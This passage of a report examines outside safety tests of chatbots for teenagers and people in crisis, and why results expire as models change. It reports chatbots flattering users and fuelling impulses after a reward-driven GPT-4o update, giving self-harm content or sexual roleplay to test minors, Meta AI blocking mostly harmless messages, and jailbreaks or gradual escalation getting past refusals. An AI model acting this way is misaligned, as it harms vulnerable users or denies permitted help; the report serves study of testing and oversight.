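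Meta AI, by contrast, did well because a classifier cut off 87% of its conversations, mostly in response to the harmless opening messages. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything would score 0% on this test. Steel and colleagues chose not to measure excessive caution because they expect competition to correct it. Meta AI's 5% is also far below its 97% in *Killer Apps*. Meta's fix may account for some of the difference, but the two tests also used different prompts and standards, since a map or an address can count as help without amounting to full compliance. Neither number alone is a good basis for ranking Meta AI.

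The researchers also recorded whether the chatbots offered a crisis line or similar help in the self-harm conversations. Claude's app did so in 11 of 12, ChatGPT's in 6 and Gemini's in 5. Meta AI blocked 10 of its 12 outright. The chatbots made 86% of their referrals by the fourth reply, and a chatbot that hadn't offered help by then rarely did so later. In three conversations the chatbot gave both a referral and the harmful content, so a count of referrals, like the one in OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, can include conversations where the safeguards failed.

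Google released a newer Gemini model during the audit. Attacks on the self-harm requests through the API succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with the newer model, down from 10 of 12 with the older one. The newer model did worse on some other requests, so Gemini didn't improve overall.

### Short tests and long conversations

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges. Three months later, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) described the same problem in four assistants. Its researchers worked with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI on teen accounts, and Claude without teen protections because Anthropic has no version for minors. The tests covered 13 mental health conditions, first with single explicit messages and then with conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually.

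The chatbots often replied well to the single messages, and Common Sense Media credited the companies with significant improvement in handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm. In the longer conversations, the chatbots missed clues that together pointed to a crisis, got sidetracked, or offered physical explanations for psychiatric symptoms. The assessment's key takeaways don't give failure rates, so it is hard to say how much worse the chatbots did in long conversations. Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5 also suggest that performance is worse in longer conversations.

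These findings agree with OpenAI's statement but don't show that length was the cause. The long conversations also had subtler content, which a chatbot might miss even in a first message. Persistence is another possible cause. Live Science needed only three questions to get an answer that ChatGPT had withheld when asked directly.

The McGill audit also can't show whether a chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. Its charts show harm rising over 20 turns, but they plot the highest score each attack had reached so far, which can never fall. A chatbot whose safeguards never weakened would produce the same pattern, because a longer attack gives it more chances to fail. To isolate the effect of length, a tester could send the same risky message at the start of some conversations and after 100 ordinary messages in others, then compare the failure rates.

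The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, a company could shorten conversations or repeat its safety instructions partway through. If long conversations only give a determined user more attempts, she could get the same result from a series of short chats.

Even the longest of these tests were much shorter than the cases that prompted them. The CCDH's conversations lasted up to two hours, while Adam Raine's went on for months. *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to real use by spreading 25 prompts from a fictional drinker over seven simulated days. Steel and colleagues used new accounts with no chat history, so the results may not hold for someone whose chatbot has a long record of their troubles.

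### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

Common Sense Media ran a large set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. After the launch, it confirmed that the same kinds of account had the new teen mode and ran the same prompts again. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts from the two rounds and rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

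Some protections held up. In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reported for Axios that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally withheld instructions for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. That is a better result than the CCDH got from its three accounts a year earlier, although the two groups used different prompts.

ChatGPT was less reliable at recognising when a teenager needed outside help. After the launch, it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. It also fell below Common Sense Media's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. ChatGPT could show more hotlines and still miss a quarter of the teenagers who need one, so to answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to estimate how many should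 have seen a hotline and didn't.

The parental alerts performed worst. Testers used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a 30-minute conversation in which a tester wrote that she needed a plan to end her life, and no alert was sent. Testers triggered only two alerts across 450 prompts, according to *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts, which suggested to Common Sense Media that the system responds to accumulated history and not to the severity of what a teenager writes.

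OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. This is a serious objection, because the older accounts had both more history and more time to link than the new ones. A tester could find out which difference mattered by linking a new account, leaving it for a few days and then sending the same messages. Even if OpenAI is right, parents may believe for several hours that alerts are working when they aren't.

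Common Sense Media also tested ChatGPT's age prediction by registering accounts as adults and then telling the chatbot that the user was 13. Over many days, none of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age. OpenAI said that it deliberately relies on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some additional protection in the meantime. The test was imperfect because a real 13-year-old would also differ from an adult tester in when and how they used ChatGPT. But it shows that children can't count on getting the teen protections by telling ChatGPT their age.

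Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagree partly about what OpenAI had promised. Parents can set Study Hours, during which eligible new chats start in a tutoring mode, but testers found that a teenager could leave that mode by deleting a short prefix. Common Sense Media counts this as a failure of the control. OpenAI told Axios that it had allowed this on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts.

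### Mental health apps, and two that disappeared

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports on five chatbots sold specifically for mental health. Common Sense Media researchers tested them with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab between January and April 2026. The team had more than 3,100 exchanges with the apps, and psychiatrists reviewed all the transcripts.

Wysa, a consumer app with over 6 million users, received the worst rating, "unacceptable". It played adult sexual games with test users aged 13 and praised eating disorder behaviour such as purging. A user could also leave its suicide crisis pathway with a single denial. These findings cover only the consumer app, not the separate product Wysa offers to institutions for children and young people.

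Two apps that schools provide did much better. Alongside received a "low" risk rating and Sonar a "minimal" one. When testers simulated a crisis, a person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The researchers attributed these results to the way the products use staff, since the underlying technology was no better. In Sonar, a human coach sends every message and the AI only makes suggestions. Alongside lets students talk to a chatbot but alerts school staff when the risk rises.

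The good result comes from only a few simulated crises, and Alongside's system labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". A counsellor who relied on that label might have overlooked the student.

The other two apps disappeared while the tests were under way. Earkick left Apple's App Store in April 2026. Youper left both the Apple and Google stores late that month, shortly after Common Sense Media had sent its preliminary findings to all five companies. Together the two had reported more than 3 million users. Neither company publicly explained the withdrawal, so the timing doesn't establish that the tests caused it. Because people could no longer get the apps, Common Sense Media decided not to publish separate ratings for them and used their results only as examples of wider problems. Withdrawing an app can therefore prevent a published rating, whatever the company's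 reason for doing so.

### Who writes the prompts

Several of these tests used leading prompts, in which the tester pushes the chatbot towards a bad answer. As with red-teaming, the results don't show how often ordinary users would get such answers, but some of the prompts are more realistic than others. A curious teenager might well claim that a request is "for a presentation", as the CCDH did. Users are less likely to escalate deliberately over 20 steps, as the McGill attacker did. Common Sense Media's 2025 scenarios are more realistic because they drew on what Stanford's psychiatrists had seen in their patients, but clinicians mostly meet young people who are already getting help.

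Invented personas have a related weakness, because a new account registered to "Bridget, 13" lacks the months of ordinary homework questions that a real girl's account might contain. That history could help the chatbot detect a change in her, or it could make the chatbot less cautious. A tester would have to compare accounts with and without it to find out.

Most of the testers also want lawmakers to act. *Fake Friend* calls for online safety laws to cover chatbots, and Steel and colleagues present their audit as evidence for Canada's bill. Torney described Common Sense Media's tests to the US Senate (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). Such groups have a reason to choose alarming prompts and publicise the worst replies.

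Common Sense Media's institute takes funding from industry, including from makers of products it evaluates, which can create a conflict of interest. The institute says it keeps full editorial independence. Steel and colleagues disclose that they used Claude to help write their code and their report. They had a model from a company outside the audit grade the replies, so no product graded its own replies.

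Bias of this kind is less worrying because the testers also reported good results. The CCDH singled out Claude for discouraging violence, and Common Sense Media gave Sonar its lowest risk rating. The CCDH recorded refusals from Claude and McGill found low success rates for it, using different prompts and graders, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. The CCDH also printed the 60 prompts from *Fake Friend*, so sceptics can rerun them. McBain likewise wanted his 30 questions to become a standard test that third parties could repeat.

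### Which safety measures the tests could check

Outside testers have learned most about the safety measures that appear in a chatbot's replies. When a measure depends on internal software or staff, testers can usually see only whether anything happened.

| Measure | Where it worked | Where it failed | What testers could not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | Claude's app, in 11 of 12 self-harm attacks | ChatGPT for Teens, in over a quarter of warranted cases | Whether users contact the service |
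| Refusal of harmful requests | Claude under attack; ChatGPT for Teens on sexual roleplay | Gemini and ChatGPT under attack | How often real users push as hard |
| Parental alerts | Some accounts with a long sensitive history | New linked accounts, though OpenAI disputes the test | Cases that staff reviewed and set aside |
| Age prediction | No confirmed switch to teen mode | Adult accounts whose users said they were 13 | The error rate among real users |

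The tests described here do not measure whether break reminders shorten chatbot use or how often OpenAI's router sends distressed users to a reasoning model.

Age limits are easier to examine at sign-up. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four products they studied verified age when a user opened an account. Anthropic, for instance, requires a facial age estimate or an identity document only if it later detects signs that a user is under 18. Outsiders can't tell how many minors it misses, because none of the four companies publishes error rates for its age estimates.

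## Why a test result expires when the chatbot changes

Every test described so far measured one version of a chatbot on particular days. Companies update their chatbots many times a year, often without renaming them, so an old result may no longer apply.

### What would have to stay the same

Suppose a tester finds in March that a chatbot fails in 2% of her test conversations. That figure is still right in June if the chatbot is as likely to fail in each of those conversations as it was in March. The replies needn't match word for word, since they vary from day to day. If she also used the 2% to estimate failures among real users, that estimate is still right only if their conversations have stayed similar too.

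She can rely on the old figure if the chatbot is still the same version, served to the same kind of account. If the version has changed, the March result has expired, meaning that it is no longer good evidence on its own of how often the chatbot fails. The new version might still fail 2% of the time, or less often.

Much can change while the product's name stays the same:

- **Model weights**, the numbers that a model learns in training. In the year after GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That is about one every ten weeks.
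- **Hidden instructions.** The version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts in three incidents in 2025. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, attribute them to rogue employees or bad updates.
- **Filters.** A company can raise the score at which a self-harm classifier blocks a reply and leave the model alone.
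- **Routing.** In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported.
- **Memory.** Two users of the same model can get different replies because the chatbot has stored different things about them.
- **Age classification.** If OpenAI's software decides after two weeks that a user is probably 16, her account switches to the teen settings, even though OpenAI has released nothing new.
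- **Serving software.** Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies in 2025. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin and colleagues.
- **Staged rollouts**, in which a company gives a new version to some users before others. Two testers can then get different versions on the same day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

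OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

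OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the launch:

| Check | What OpenAI saw | What the check missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results | They were too narrow to catch sycophancy |
| Experts chatting with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Nothing that stopped the launch | They focused on malicious users, with some questions on topics such as suicide and health |
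| Trial with a small number of users | People seemed to like the model | The ratings and usage data gave too little detail about sycophancy |

OpenAI therefore had good numbers and some uneasy experts. It went with the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman announced on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow later that day.

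A tester who ran the same conversations on Wednesday, Saturday and early Monday could have tested three versions, all called GPT-4o: the old model, the new one, and the new one with corrected instructions. She might not have known, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it. The company has since promised to explain even small updates, to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

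A new test is useful only if it covers the behaviour that changed, so repeating an old test might not have exposed the problem. OpenAI had already tested replies about suicide and health, and those tests did not stop the launch. An outsider who reran a set of suicide questions that Saturday might also have found nothing new, while the same model encouraged an angry user to do something rash.

### Detecting a change from outside

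OpenAI caught the problem within days because it could watch usage and feedback across the whole product. Outsiders have to compare replies collected at different times.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%.

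The researchers also checked how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. When they ran an opinion survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed. The first two figures help a reader judge how much of the 27% was ordinary randomness.

A similar overall score can hide many individual changes. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical exam fell by only about four points between the March and June versions, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. A large change in score can also mislead. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed them, 70% of the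 programs passed, up from 52% in March. An automated grader that looks for one particular hotline sentence could similarly record a failure when a chatbot has only rephrased it.

OpenAI had labelled those snapshots as different versions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, addressed the harder case in which nobody has announced a change. Their method can compare replies from the same service at two different times:

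1. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts, say 25, ten times each, and saves the 250 replies. She does the same on a later date.
2. She takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word).
3. She averages this count for pairs of old replies, for pairs of new replies, and for mixed pairs of one old and one new. The distance between the versions is the old average plus the new average, minus twice the mixed average.
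4. She shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the replies, recalculates the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The shuffled distances show how large a gap chance alone can produce.
5. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, she concludes that the chatbot has changed.

Suppose the replies are 50 tokens long. Two old replies match at 20 positions on average, two new ones at 22, and an old and a new one at 15. The distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. If only four of 1,000 shuffles reach 12, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

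In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across a range of alterations, such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of the models Meta released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

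The test can miss some changes because it compares how often each token appears at each position, but not which tokens appear together. For example, a chatbot might once have answered "Don't panic" half the time and "Please call" the other half. If it now answers "Don't call" and "Please panic" equally often, each word is as common in its position as before, so the expected distance is zero even though the advice is the opposite. Real changes are rarely so neat, but the test was also weak at detecting one real change, a small reduction in numerical precision.

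Whether a test detects a change also depends on its prompts. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue passages from Wikipedia and could detect that a model had been trained further on computer code, so a change in the weights can show up on unrelated prompts. But a new filter that acts only on messages about self-harm would not change the Wikipedia replies, so this test would miss it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that a pass doesn't prove that a reseller is serving the promised model.

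Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers they contacted wouldn't share details, and two others didn't respond. They detected no changes on the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. This is reassuring for developers who use those services, but it is little evidence about ChatGPT, where OpenAI can change layers other than the model.

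Only 23% of the services reachable through one large gateway returned token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method needs only the text of the replies. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can make it produce the same one every time. In 23 days of checks on 53 services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

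These methods can show that something has changed, but not what the company did or whether users are now less safe. They also rely on developer settings that ordinary chatbot apps don't offer, such as one that makes replies less random.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) measured behaviour more directly, by running the same 14 scenarios about conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience in the ChatGPT app and through the API. In the app, research assistants pasted in a simulated user's messages by hand, for 20 turns at a time. GPT-4o referred the user to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, although OpenAI offers that API model for evaluating how the app behaves.

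The researchers also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with August results on the same scenarios. In August, bad behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, outweighed good ones, such as pushing back, by roughly ten to one. In October, the good outweighed the bad by about as much. Each test used 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the reversal is hard to explain by chance. The service's name ended in "latest", so OpenAI had not promised that it would stay fixed. A reader who saw the August results labelled only "GPT-5" would have had the wrong idea of how the service behaved by October.

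A test can also miss a change because of the settings it uses. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of the models could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused these changes deliberately in small models, so the result may not carry over to ChatGPT. But OpenAI's router can switch a user between models that reason and models that don't, and a tester who reaches only one kind could miss a change in the other.

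### How many conversations a comparison needs

A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot has become less safe has to compare failure rates, which takes far more conversations than detecting a change. Suppose that the old version fails 2% of the time and the new one 4%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the versions are equally safe. The usual formula gives the number of independent conversations she needs with each version:

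*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference she wants to detect. With 1,140 conversations per version, she should see about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one. With 300 per version, she would expect 6 and 12 and have only about a 30% chance of a statistically significant result.

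| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Independent conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 4% | 8% | About 550 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,320 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The failure rate doubles in every row, but a doubling is harder to detect when failures are rare. When failures are common, a difference is usually hard to detect because it is small. The CCDH used 120 prompts per model, but it would have needed about 460 independent prompts per model to reliably detect a gap as large as the one it reported between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

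Replies to rephrased questions, like replies to repeated prompts, aren't independent. Kaplan wrote six wordings of most questions, so he counted each question as one unit. If the replies to six wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, and the tester needs about 3,990 replies (six for each of 665 questions) to match 1,140 independent conversations. She can save some effort by giving both versions of the chatbot the same questions, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

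A tester who finds no difference between the two versions should report how large a difference she could have missed. For example, if both versions fail in 23 of 1,140 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about −1.1 to +1.1 percentage points, so the new version could still be failing 1.5 times as often as the old one.

The tester also needs access to the old version, unless she collected enough conversations before it disappeared. If she collected only 300, she would have only about a 70% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, even with unlimited conversations on the new version. If the company kept an unchanged copy of the old version, called a snapshot, she could go back and collect the rest.

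### "That was an older version"

Companies often respond to bad results by pointing out that the product has changed. For instance, after the CCDH's tests with users who seemed to be planning attacks, Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models.

A test result can stop being accurate for a product when the model behind it changes. In *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, GPT-5.4 scored 70% for discouraging self-harm and GPT-4o scored 30%. It would be unfair to use the GPT-4o result to describe a product that now runs GPT-5.4. But newer models don't always do better. On the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 28%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with a lower version number, scored 52%.

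Much of a criticism can also remain valid after a chatbot improves. Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much bad behaviour per turn from GPT-4o in the app as from GPT-5. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, so OpenAI could not have used the new model to dismiss the complaint about flattery.

To answer a criticism of an earlier version, the company should identify both versions, explain what it changed and show that the new version does better on the same kind of conversation. Testers who have kept their prompts can check this by running them again. Common Sense Media reran its prompts on ChatGPT for Teens and found that some protections had become worse. Adding new prompts is also wise, because a company that has seen the old ones could fix those particular replies without solving the wider problem.

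The reply makes a criticism hard to check when the company gives none of this information and has withdrawn the old version. Outsiders can still test the current chatbot, but they can't retest the old one to find out whether the original result was a fluke or whether the company's fix caused the improvement. By the time they publish again, the company may have released another update. McBain's team published its study ten months after testing. At GPT-4o's rate of one major update every ten weeks, a company would release about four in that time. A company could therefore give the same reply to almost any careful study, whether or not it had fixed anything.

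A newer version is also irrelevant when the criticism concerns the past. In a lawsuit over a death in April 2025, the relevant version is the one the person used. If testers find the same failure in several successive versions, their being out of date doesn't explain why the company's checks kept missing it.

Results that favor the company also expire. In October 2025 Denver7 reported OpenAI's 65% reduction in poor replies about suicide and self-harm as a result for "the latest version of ChatGPT", which was then an update to GPT-5. OpenAI has released several models since, so it can't use that result to defend today's ChatGPT, just as critics can't use a GPT-4o test to condemn it. The company can repeat its tests on each new model, as it has done for some of them since GPT-5.1, and the newest scores are then the ones to cite.

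## When a changed chatbot should be tested again

If a test result applies only to the version tested, someone has to decide which changes require new tests, because few operators would rerun every test after every change. GPT-4o got a major update about every ten weeks, not counting smaller edits to instructions and filters.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is to test every year or every two years, regardless of what has changed. Operators can plan for the test, and nobody has to argue about which changes require a new one. But a chatbot with a major update every ten weeks goes through about ten versions in two years, so the results of a two-yearly test would match the version in use for only the first tenth of that time. Operators also know the test date in advance and can delay a risky change until the test is over.

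Testing before every large change keeps results current but delays each release. Someone also has to decide which changes count as large. And because only changes to the product trigger a test, the rule misses changes in how people use it, such as a new jailbreak that spreads among teenagers.

An operator could instead test continuously. *RADE* (2026), a paper on running language models safely, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a new set. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which the new version produces a different type of outcome, such as a refusal instead of an answer. If 30 of 1,000 requests switch from a hotline referral to an ordinary answer, the drift is 3%, and the tester knows which 30 replies to read. But the measure does not count changes in content within the same type of outcome, so a chatbot that began to give the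 wrong hotline number would show no drift.

If clinicians grade continuous tests at ten minutes a conversation, each round of 300 conversations would take them 50 hours, so the operator would have to leave most of the grading to automated systems. If tests run only after release, problems also reach users before they are found. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) objects that such testing only shifts the burden of uncertainty to others, in this case the chatbot's users.

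Under the last rule, the operator and a reviewer agree in advance which changes can go ahead without a new review and which tests each change must pass. The operator can then release routine updates quickly. However, drafting the agreement takes work up front, and it covers only the changes they foresaw.

### California's rule

California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, requires tests of companion chatbots on a set schedule and before substantial modifications. State law defines companion chatbots as those that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, defines a substantial modification as an update to a chatbot that "materially changes its functionality or performance".

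From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it makes a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in California. It must summarise its test results for each kind of harm the law covers, describe its methods and document what it did to reduce the risks. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests.

Outside audits are less frequent. The first is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot is released after that date, and later audits are due every two years. An operator needs an earlier audit only if it plans a substantial modification and its own risk assessment "shows an increased child safety risk".

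Earlier drafts of the bill relied more on fixed schedules. A California Legislature committee analysis describes annual independent audits, and for a time the bill also required annual risk assessments. The final law sets no schedule for risk assessments. Lawmakers also deleted a requirement to complete one by July 2027, so a chatbot already on the market then seems to need none until its first substantial modification.

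The law doesn't define "materially". *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what companies disclose after release, finds that existing rules rarely tie terms like "substantial modification" to a clear behavioural threshold. Suppose an update raises the share of missed crisis referrals from 2% to 3%. Operators could disagree about whether that change is material, because it is an increase of only one percentage point but also means that failures have risen by half.

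### When the operator judges its own change

An operator therefore decides, before any auditor is involved, whether the change is material and, if so, whether it makes the chatbot riskier for children. It has to wait for an audit before releasing the update only if it answers yes to both questions. It also chooses the tests it uses to answer the second question.

An operator can misjudge in good faith whether an update is material or adds risk. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, its automated tests looked good, and it had no release test for sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days. Under a rule like SB 1119's, the company could have concluded that the update was not material, or that it was material but no riskier, and either conclusion would have let it release the update without an audit.

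An early audit might not have caught the problem either. SB 1119 requires only a controls audit, so the auditor doesn't have to run new conversations. But she could have asked why OpenAI gave its experts' unease less weight than its test scores.

SB 1119 gives operators reasons to be honest. They must keep the documents an auditor needs for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years. The auditor must report material departures from the law and certify the results under penalty of perjury. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. But if an operator wrongly clears an update just after an audit, the next auditor may not review that decision for two years. The law doesn't require the operator to publish the risk assessment, so outside testers can't check it in the meantime.

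There is a good argument for leaving the first judgement to the operator. The operator knows most about what it changed, and making every update wait for an auditor would delay those that make children safer. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. Operators might also save up many small changes for one big release, which would make it harder to identify which one caused a problem.

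Lawmakers could still let the operator decide whether most updates need a new test, but always require an outside test when the underlying model is replaced or when performance on a fixed set of conversations drops by a stated amount. *Silent Updates* proposes a similar graded system, in which a change in capability triggers a new evaluation, drift in behaviour triggers updated documentation, and a changed component triggers disclosure.

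### Agreeing changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets makers of AI medical devices agree changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on new patient data.
2. For each change, it specifies the data, the tests and the results that would count as a pass.
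3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and the effect of making all of them.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. The maker can then release a listed change that passes its tests without applying again. If a change fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

The guidance isn't binding, but it is based on a 2022 law, and a maker that departs from an approved plan will probably need a new application. The FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts: the planned changes, the methods for testing them and the assessment of their impact.

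In California, the operator decides whether to retest after it has built the update, when testing could delay the launch. A medical device maker commits to a pass mark before making a change, and a regulator has to accept it. This works only if the change and the acceptable result are both specific. The FDA recommends listing a limited number of changes, which must keep the device within its intended use. A plan could cover adjustments to a chatbot's self-harm filter, but "a better model" would be too vague, especially for an assistant that people use for many purposes, from homework to coping with grief.

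The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. *Article 3* defines this as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. It exempts changes that a system makes by continuing to learn, if the company determined and assessed them in advance.

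For most high-risk uses the Act lists, the company carries out the assessment itself, so the EU has the same weakness as California. CERRE adds that companies can choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment, because changes they foresee in it won't require a new one.

These rules don't yet apply. EU lawmakers have amended Article 43, and William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new starting dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most consumer chatbots will fall outside the rules anyway, because the high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. CERRE points out that general-purpose chatbots usually have no initial assessment to compare a change against.

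### Four changes to one chatbot

The table applies the three approaches to four changes an operator might make. The last column shows what would follow if the chatbot counted as high-risk in the EU.

| Change | SB 1119 | FDA-style plan | EU definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | New risk assessment | Probably too broad for a plan | Substantial if unplanned and compliance suffers |
| Warmer tone | Depends on whether the operator calls it material | Possible, with limits on errors and flattery | Depends on the effect on accuracy and robustness |
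| Memory switched on | Risk assessment for a new feature, none when a parent changes a setting | Possible, if the plan covers tests with stored histories | Substantial if unplanned and compliance suffers |
| Small filter edit | Probably nothing | A good candidate | Not substantial if planned |

A chatbot needs the fullest retest when it gets a new model, and the retest should include the parts that the operator didn't change. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm. Updating the first system can make the second less reliable, even if the second is unchanged. Likewise, a filter trained to recognise one model's dangerous replies may miss those of a model that phrases them differently.

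*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth also made models more sycophantic, even though the researchers' instructions for making replies warmer included preserving every factual detail. After a seemingly cosmetic change like this, an operator should retest factual accuracy and crisis conversations as well as asking whether users like the new tone. Where children use the chatbot, the operator also has a legal reason to retest, because SB 1119 requires reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery.

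Memory can weaken a chatbot's safety even when the stored facts are harmless. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most categories of harm, attacks succeeded more often against chatbots with harmless memories than against the same models without memory. The effect was largest in systems that stored detailed episodes and smallest in one that stored more abstract memories. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that replies became more deferential and agreeable with memory on. Testers therefore need to use accounts with realistic histories and test again if the operator redesigns the memory.

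SB 1119 turns memory off by default for children and lets a parent turn it on. Turning it on changes how the chatbot behaves for that child, even though the operator hasn't released an update. A rule that requires retesting only after updates wouldn't cover this change, so the operator has to test both settings before launch.

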